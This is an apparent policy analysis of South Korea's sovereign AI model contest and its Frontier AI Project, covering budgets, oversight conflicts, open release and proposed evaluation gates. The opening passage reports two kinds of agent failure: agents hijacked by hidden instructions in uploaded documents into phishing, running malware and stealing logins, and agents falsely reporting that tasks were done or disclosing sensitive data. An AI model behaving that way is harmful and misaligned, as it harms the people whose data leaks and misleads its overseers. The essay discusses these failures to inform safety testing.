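An agent needs different tests because it can act as well as answer. If the labour ministry let its benefits assistant open case files and send emails, an applicant could upload a document containing a hidden instruction to email other people's records to an outside address. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ministry couldn't judge its risk from the ratio alone, because rates of 12%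 and 1% give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. In a joint test by the South Korean and Singaporean institutes, agents given ordinary tasks sometimes looked up or disclosed sensitive data inappropriately. Some reported finishing a task without running the tool it required. Agents that did the work well didn't reliably handle data properly, so a high usability score can't replace a test of data handling. If the benefits assistant handled 10,000 cases a day and mishandled data in 0.1% of them, that would be ten cases a day.

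### Protecting the weights

A developer that keeps its weights closed has to protect them from theft. The need is clearest for South Korea's planned public-sector security model, because a thief could use it to look for flaws in government systems. Neither round's published criteria cover weight security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024) list South Korea's National Intelligence Service among the agencies behind them, so the government has relevant expertise outside the science ministry.

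To test this protection, the government could hire specialists to try to steal a dummy file the size of the model from the training cluster. They should try both from outside and with an ordinary employee's login. Limiting the speed of outgoing connections is a simple defence. A 314-gigabyte model like Motif 3 takes about four minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, but almost three days at 10 megabits a second, which would give security staff a reasonable chance to notice.

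### Why an open release is hard to reverse

South Korea's contest encourages open releases because the original plan gave credit for models that others derive from a team's work. Open weights help ministries and small companies adopt a domestic model, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could train a new filter for Fable 5 and apply it to every user at once, but if Upstage published a safer version of Solar Open 2, people could keep using the old one. People who want to misuse an open model can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

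Testers should therefore fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals before release, measure what it can then do, and compare the result with the best models already available for download. If a Korean model is much worse than Kimi K3 at building cyberattacks, releasing it gives attackers little they don't already have. This is probably true of the models now in the contest, which scored far below Kimi K3 on general tests, though only a cyber test could confirm this. The comparison will be closer for the Frontier AI Project, which aims to match the best Chinese open models.

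A staged release would give testers more time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for up to 11 days before the deadline for releasing its weights, and a government could require a month. During that month, the developer could still fix or withdraw the model. The delay would be a small loss to Korean companies, which might use the model for years.

### When one ministry funds, promotes and judges

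A safety test is useful only if someone is willing to act on a bad result. South Korea's science ministry pays the teams, gives them the title "K-AI company" and decides which ones stay in the programme. It agreed August's criteria with the teams, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). When Motif objected to its elimination, the ministry promised to review the objection (Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

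None of this proves that the ministry judged dishonestly. But the ministry initially withheld August's scores, partly because it feared stigmatising companies. It would presumably find it much harder to announce that a model it had funded helps people write malware than to publish those scores, especially just before a planned launch.

Korea's AI Safety Institute isn't fully independent either. It belongs to ETRI, a research institute under the ministry. ETRI was a member of NC AI's consortium in the first round, so the institute was helping to assess a model that its parent was helping to build. NC AI came last, so there is no sign of favouritism, but the arrangement was bad. The institute also describes supporting Korean companies' competitiveness and expansion abroad as part of its job.

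The United States has a similar problem because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The jailbreak figures may be accurate, but a buyer in Seoul has good reason to want another institute to repeat the tests.

South Korea could separate these roles without creating a new agency. The National Assembly could fund the safety institute directly for several years at a time, so that the science ministry couldn't cut its budget after a bad result. The institute could publish its tests and pass marks before the teams finish training. Singapore's institute could repeat the most important tests. If a model failed, a minister from another department could decide whether to release it and publicly explain the decision. Outside evaluators might get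 less help from the teams, so they would need a legal right to see the weights and training logs.

The ministries that use the models could provide another check. A labour ministry that would have to apologise if its records leaked has more reason to test thoroughly than a science ministry that wants a successful launch. CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when US federal agencies buy AI, according to NIST. South Korea's institute has already helped assess AI before the National Assembly used it.

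### Do more national programmes make AI more dangerous?

Critics of national frontier programmes worry that more competitors will make developers less cautious. Each government that sees another building a model has a reason to hurry, and cutting back on safety tests is an easy way to save time. The Asia Business Daily reported that the American restrictions on Mythos strengthened the case for domestic models in other countries. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung has said that leading countries increasingly treat AI models as national security assets.

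Each additional developer able to build a seriously dangerous model also raises the chance that someone will decide to release one openly, however careful the others are. If each developer independently had an illustrative 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such release would be 23% with five developers (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>) and 40% with ten.

이 (2026) reports in *세계 AI 기업 안전 성적표…9개 기업 중 'C+'가 최고점* that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, in a July 2026 comparison of safety practices at nine AI companies, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. These grades fit the worry that companies trying to catch up neglect safety, though nine companies are too few to establish a pattern.

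Supporters of national programmes argue that without them, a few companies in two countries would control the most powerful AI, and those companies and their governments would decide who may use or examine it. Britain faced this risk in September, when the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving British testers early access. A country with its own developers would always have some advanced models to study, including versions from before their safety training.

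Concentration is a problem, but a domestic model reduces it only if people would choose it over the alternatives. The argument about skills is weaker than it looks, because Britain's institute does some of the best public testing in the world even though Britain has no national frontier model. Singapore's institute also did useful work on agents by testing other developers' models. A country that mainly wants to evaluate AI can hire testers and rent chips for much less than 4.7 trillion won.

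South Korea's present contest probably adds little to either danger. Its models are well behind the frontier, so they give American companies no reason to speed up, and attackers can already download better ones. The Frontier AI Project could add more, especially if its developer releases the weights of a model that is better at cyberattacks than any other open model. The government could instead offer such a model only as a hosted service for Korean users. That would preserve much of its value as insurance against a cut-off, but foreign companies and researchers would have less reason to adopt it.

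## Deciding whether to continue, enlarge or stop

If an evaluation shows that domestic models are far behind, a government can keep dividing its chips among several teams, give them all to one team, lower the goal, switch to building applications or end the programme. Money already spent shouldn't affect the choice. South Korea's third round costs about 120 billion won in GPU rental. Suppose it had a 10% chance of producing a model worth 800 billion won to the country, and would build skills worth 30 billion whether or not it succeeded. The expected benefit would be 110 billion won, so the government should stop, however much the earlier rounds cost. With a 15% chance, the expected benefit would be 150 billion won, so it should continue.

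Giving all the chips to one team allows a larger training run but leaves no replacement if that team fails. If that team had a 60% chance of success, three teams with a third of the chips each would be as likely to produce at least one success if each had about a 26% chance (1 − 0.74<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.6). This assumes that the teams fail independently. Because they buy the same chips and read the same papers, their failures are likely to be correlated, and each would need a better chance than 26%. Dividing the chips is no use if a third is too few for any team to succeed.

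Lowering the goal is reasonable if the easier target still serves a purpose, such as providing a backup in case developers stop releasing free models. Turning to applications suits a country whose models are adequate but little used. Ending the programme makes sense when free models do everything the domestic ones do and the engineers could learn as much elsewhere.

### How South Korea reached its decision

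The South Korean government kept the Foundation Model Project, redirected its models towards industry and public services, and proposed a much larger Frontier AI Project. It made much of this decision before the August gate. According to 이, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry began its review in April, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, and consulted companies and experts until mid-June. Those consulted agreed that competition had moved to a different level, and the ministry concluded that the existing project was too small a response.

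In a parliamentary hearing, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha referred to a draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to the finance authorities on 29 May, before the consultation ended. In July, when newspapers reported a plan for 5 trillion won and 10,000 GPUs, the ministry replied that nothing was settled (이데일리, *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요”*, 2026). The cabinet approved a budget with almost exactly those figures on 1 September, two weeks after the ministry announced the second-round results. The August scores helped decide which teams stayed in the programme, but apparently not whether to enlarge it.

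Ryu said the companies and experts also agreed that South Korea could compete at the frontier only by concentrating its resources. But most of the planned increase in computing power would come from buying new chips. At 8-bit precision, the 10,000 planned Vera Rubins have about 39 times the computing power of one contest team's 1,000 B200s. If the government divided them among three developers, each would still have about thirteen times as much as a team has now, so giving them all to one developer adds only a factor of three. The case for spending more is therefore stronger than the case for a single developer.

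The announcement confused many people. After reports that the ministry might abandon the Foundation Model Project, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote on Facebook on 30 September that the project would continue and that the country should attempt frontier AI too (이). Two days later Ryu told reporters that the ministry was still considering how to support the two finalists in 2027. The ministry clarified that night that the planned support would go ahead and that the Frontier AI Project was a separate new programme.

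### What the National Assembly approved

On 2 December the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The budget included 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent to start developing a top-level domestic model, according to 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The same items totalled 4.675 trillion won in the September proposal, so the usually quoted figure of 4.7 trillion appears to differ only because of rounding.

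*정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (이데일리, 2026) reported in September that the money is to come from the new Future Response Fund, which the government designed to smooth swings in tax revenue and pay for long-term investments. Members of both main parties had asked for more parliamentary control over the fund, and the opposition People Power Party warned that ministers could use it as pocket money and avoid proper scrutiny (박, 2026, *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”*). In the final deal, the parties created the fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The deal seems to have left the frontier money almost unchanged.

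Lawmakers therefore approved the money before anyone had published a performance target, a company structure or selection criteria. Ryu had promised to open the call for bids as soon as the budget passed, but no public notice of one appeared in the first days after the vote.

| Step | Planned date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for bids for the Frontier AI Project | As soon as the budget passes | No public notice |
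| End of the third Foundation Model round | End of January 2027 | Under way |
| Choice of two Foundation Model finalists | Mid-February | Scoring rules unpublished |
| Choice of the frontier developer | February at the earliest | Selection criteria unpublished |
| Start of frontier development | March | – |

The timetable is tight. 안 reports that Ryu expects the required review of the investment by the Korea Development Bank, a state-owned lender, to take considerable time. The ministry also plans to invite bids before the third-round results exist, although it wants to use those results when it chooses the frontier developer. 이 (2026) reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that an expert who had judged the contest complained that this would confuse the companies. The ministry could reduce the confusion by publishing how many points a finalist's place is worth, even if that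 number is zero.

### From grants to shares

The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the two Foundation Model finalists. Bae told the National Assembly on 23 October that this would have raised each company's support from about 1,000 GPUs to 10,000 or more, and that people might have accused the government of favouring particular companies (서). The ministry therefore switched to an open call and chose to take equity instead of giving grants. According to Nam, Ryu also argued that equity could eventually let the public share in the returns.

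The open call is a good answer to the charge of favouritism, provided the criteria don't fit only one bidder. Equity is a weaker answer. It gives taxpayers a claim on any profit, but a company that receives 4.7 trillion won of public capital is still favoured over its rivals. The same budget also introduces equity investment to other research funding, so that the state can recover its money and reinvest it (정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*).

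The ministry hasn't decided whether to set up a special-purpose company (a new firm created only for this project), which company would lead it, how the partners would combine, or whether foreigners could invest. The state's share would depend heavily on how much private investors contribute. If they match the government's 4.7 trillion won, the state might own half. If they contribute the 11 trillion won that Park mentioned, it might own about 30%. South Korean company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for major decisions such as a merger, so a 50% stake could block one, but a 30% stake might not. A government worried about foreign control should therefore write its veto into the founding agreement.

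The returns are uncertain too. If chips keep gaining 49% in performance per dollar each year and resale prices fall to match, 3.85 trillion won of GPUs would be worth about 1.7 trillion won after two years. The company would have to earn the rest from its model. It could earn more by keeping the weights closed, but ministries and small companies would benefit more from an open release. Private shareholders will probably want closed weights and parts of the government will probably want an open release, so bidders need to know the release policy before they invest.

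### Objections in parliament and from experts

Bidders have had little information so far. In October, 유 (2026) argued in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still couldn't tell what they would gain by taking part. The ministry had planned to outline the application criteria that month, but there is no public sign that it did.

The aim is also unclear. Ryu spoke of coming close to the top Chinese open models, while 이 reported a goal of surpassing those from Moonshot and Alibaba. In reply to critics such as Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, Ryu says the ministry is working with experts to replace the vague 95% standard with specific goals. That is sensible, but it would have been more useful before the budget vote, when lawmakers could have compared the goals with the cost.

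Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports two objections about waste. Choi warns against paying twice for datasets and other resources, and suggests considering upgrades to existing models. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to abandon the Foundation Model Project's models once a better Korean one exists, so he doubts that this older project needs to continue. Bae replies that the two projects serve different needs: one spreads AI through industry and the public sector, and the other addresses cybersecurity and previously unsolved problems. The ministry also says it will carry technology and people over from the older project.

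Bae's distinction is defensible if the older project's models stay small. Small models are cheaper to run, so a factory or a benefits office might prefer one even when a stronger Korean model is available. The finalists would then compete mainly with small free models such as Alibaba's. Duplicate spending on data is easier to fix because data can be copied. The government should buy rights that cover both projects and not pay again for data it already holds.

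Park's most serious complaint was about records. On 6 October he asked who had decided on the project and where, and demanded the meeting papers. Bae answered that he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities, but that it was still at the ideas stage and some minutes had not been written up (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). Bae later denied that the president had ordered the project. He said the ministry had handed over every official record. He also said the finance authorities opposed releasing the draft budget because there was no precedent, though lawmakers could inspect it.

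None of this shows impropriety, and early discussions are often informal. But "ideas stage" is an odd description of a project that the cabinet had put in its budget five weeks earlier. The missing minutes will matter more if the project fails, because nobody will be able to check what officials expected at the start. A short public document listing the options officials considered, the expected cost of each and the reasons for rejecting the others would answer most of Park's complaint.

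Park also asked whether raising 11 trillion won would put pressure on companies. In the reported exchange, Bae didn't answer directly, saying that the form of the investment was undecided and that the ministry would work with the National Assembly to make the project succeed. The concern is reasonable, because large companies depend on the government for permits and contracts and may find a request hard to refuse. A voluntary investor would want to see a business plan and would sometimes say no. The ministry could publish each investor's terms and let investors withdraw without penalty until the bank's review is complete. A shortfall in private money would then be useful evidence about the project's commercial prospects.

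### Finalists and eliminated teams

The original plan gave each of the two finalists 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027, and the ministry says they will still get them. The finalists can either join the Frontier AI Project or concentrate on adapting their models for particular industries. To join the project, a finalist has to bid against companies that never entered the contest, including start-ups. Ryu thinks the finalists' expectations deserve some recognition, perhaps an incentive or priority in the selection, but says this must not distort how the government allocates its resources.

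Eliminated teams get much less. When a reporter asked in August whether Motif Technologies would get separate support, Ryu said the company could apply to other government programmes but that special measures for it alone would be inappropriate (안). He later admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated, but said this was unavoidable because scarce resources required intense competition.

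The open call may therefore help Motif more than anyone. Under the ministry's earlier idea, only the two finalists would have received the frontier chips, so Motif's elimination would have excluded it. None of the teams knew in August that they might be competing for ten times as many GPUs. Motif, Naver Cloud and NC AI can presumably all bid now, though the ministry hasn't published eligibility rules. The ministry should state that an earlier elimination doesn't count against a bidder, especially as Motif lost on usability and the new project focuses mainly on capability.

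### Finding customers

Some critics think the budget spends too much on developing AI and too little on using it. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, collected reactions the day after the vote. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to become the first customer for domestic AI, because start-ups with good technology often lose contracts for lack of a track record, which a public contract would give them. He worries that ministries will instead build their own chatbots and take business away from start-ups.

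Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI company 42Maru, would judge the budget by how many companies grow because of AI and how much economic value they create. Others fear that large companies and research institutes will receive most of the money. Ko suggests reserving some GPUs for smaller companies and universities and publishing the allocation rules early.

The government's main response is AI for All. On 28 August, the government chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run the service, according to 서. The service's quota for other Korean companies' models could give eliminated teams a customer, though a subsidised one.

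Buying domestic models makes sense when the extra cost is less than the protection is worth. Suppose the labour ministry can buy a foreign hosted benefits assistant for 1 billion won a year or a domestic one for 1.2 billion, and both pass its tests. If it expects to lose 300 million won a year from interruptions to the foreign service, and almost nothing with the domestic one, it should pay the extra 200 million. It should choose the foreign service if it already keeps a downloaded model in reserve and expects to lose only 50 million. Officials can apply this calculation to each service without setting a national quota.

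A good purchasing rule would also require the domestic model to pass the same tests as its rivals. Otherwise, a ministry might give a weak company a record of public contracts that is no evidence of quality for later customers. Short contracts with a break clause would let the ministry end the arrangement if free models improve faster.

### A gate with rules fixed in advance

South Korea's contest ranks the teams at each gate and removes the weakest, so some teams always advance, however far behind they all are. A government would do better to decide first whether the programme deserves another round, and only then how to divide the money. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a government would have to adjust them to its own aims.

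Officials would publish the rules before the teams start their main training runs, and each team would provide five kinds of evidence:

- **Minimum standards:** The model meets the independence rules and passes a safety test, with no credit for exceeding either.
- **Lag:** Testers run the new model and older open-weight models on the same tests, and find how many months ago the best open model first did as well.
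- **Usefulness:** The model attempts hidden tasks from at least three public bodies, alongside the best free models.
- **Demand:** Customers that don't belong to the team's consortium have signed contracts to pay for the model.
- **Returns to scale:** The team shows that more computing would help.

A team can provide the last kind of evidence by training several small models with the same method. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times as much computing as the one before, fail 60%, 50% and 42% of the hidden tasks. Each step cuts failures by about a sixth, so another tenfold increase should bring them to about 35%. The team writes down that forecast, trains the larger model and lets the testers check the result. If failures stay near 42%, the method or the data is probably holding the model back, and buying 10,000 more chips would be premature.

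The National Information Society Agency could run the hidden tests, and the safety institute could run its own. The user ministries could mark the answers from their fields. A panel with no members from the science ministry, the teams or their investors would apply the rules. Bae proposed the Frontier AI Project, so he shouldn't decide whether it has succeeded. A minister could overrule the panel but would have to publish the reasons within two weeks.

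| Decision | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Enlarge | The best model meets both minimum standards, is no more than 6 months behind the best open model, beats free models on at least one set of public tasks, has outside customers and meets its scaling forecast |
| Continue at the same size | The best model meets both minimum standards and is no more than 12 months behind, but other evidence is missing or weak |
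| Narrow to applications | The best model is more than 12 months behind, but beats free models on a set of public tasks or has outside customers |
| Close | No model beats free models on any public task or has outside customers, at two gates in a row |

A team that fails a minimum standard would have until the next gate to fix the problem and would receive no new money in the meantime. Closure would require two bad results, because one may be due to bad luck or a single strong foreign release. These rules would still sometimes lead to poor decisions, and Ryu argues that AI changes too fast for a fixed plan. He also accepts that a government changing its policy must explain why new circumstances justify the change. The panel could therefore revise the rules between gates, with three months' notice and a published reason, but never after seeing the scores. Ryu plans to have the companies confirm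 in writing that they understand the third-round criteria, which would be good practice at every gate.

A government that decides to enlarge a programme can still pay in stages. It could release 20% of the 4.7 trillion won when it selects the developer, and the other 80% after a pilot run meets its forecast. If the pilot had a 40% chance of failing, this would save about 1.5 trillion won on average (0.4 × 3.76 trillion). The drawback is that Nvidia may sell the next chips to another buyer during the delay. An order that the government can cancel or reassign would reduce this problem, and may be worth a small fee.

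The founding contract should also specify what the state keeps if the programme ends. The state should have a copy of the weights, code, training data and logs, with the right to use them and to let another team continue the work. It should also keep records of failed experiments so that a later team doesn't repeat them. A small group with 100 GPUs could maintain the last model and retrain it when laws change. At the contest's rental price, those GPUs would cost about 8 billion won a year, and the rest could go to universities or AI for All.

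These terms matter more when the state holds equity. If a company fails, its creditors are paid before its shareholders, so a state that had exchanged its GPUs for shares could lose both the chips and the model. The state would be safer if it kept ownership of the GPUs, leased them to the company and stored a current copy of the weights with a public body.

### The August results under these rules

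Applying these rules to known results shows what evidence the ministry lacked. It can't be a fair test, because anyone who knows the results could choose thresholds that save a favourite team.

| Evidence | What was public in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minimum standards | The ministry checked independence; there was no published minimum for safety |
| Lag behind the best open model | About two months for Motif; more than four for the other three teams |
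| Usefulness | Marks from users, but no published comparison with free models on hidden Korean tasks |
| Demand | Experts praised commercial use by SK Telecom and Upstage, without contract figures |
| Returns to scale | No published forecasts |

The lags are measured on general English tests. Open-weight models passed Motif 3's score of 47 in the second half of June, and they had passed the other teams' scores by April at the latest. Motif was therefore well within the six-month limit for enlarging the programme, but the government had no evidence that the model beat free ones at public tasks or that its method would work with many more chips. If Motif's model had passed a safety test, the rules would have required another round of the same size and an order to collect the missing evidence by February.

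The ministry could have kept all four teams in August. Splitting the third round's 3,000 GPUs equally would have given each team 750, nearly the same as the 768 each had in the second round. The ministry could then have tested Motif's method at a larger scale and asked the other three teams to prove they were useful to paying customers. It separated frontier development from applications anyway in October, but by then it had eliminated the team with the strongest claim to the frontier work.
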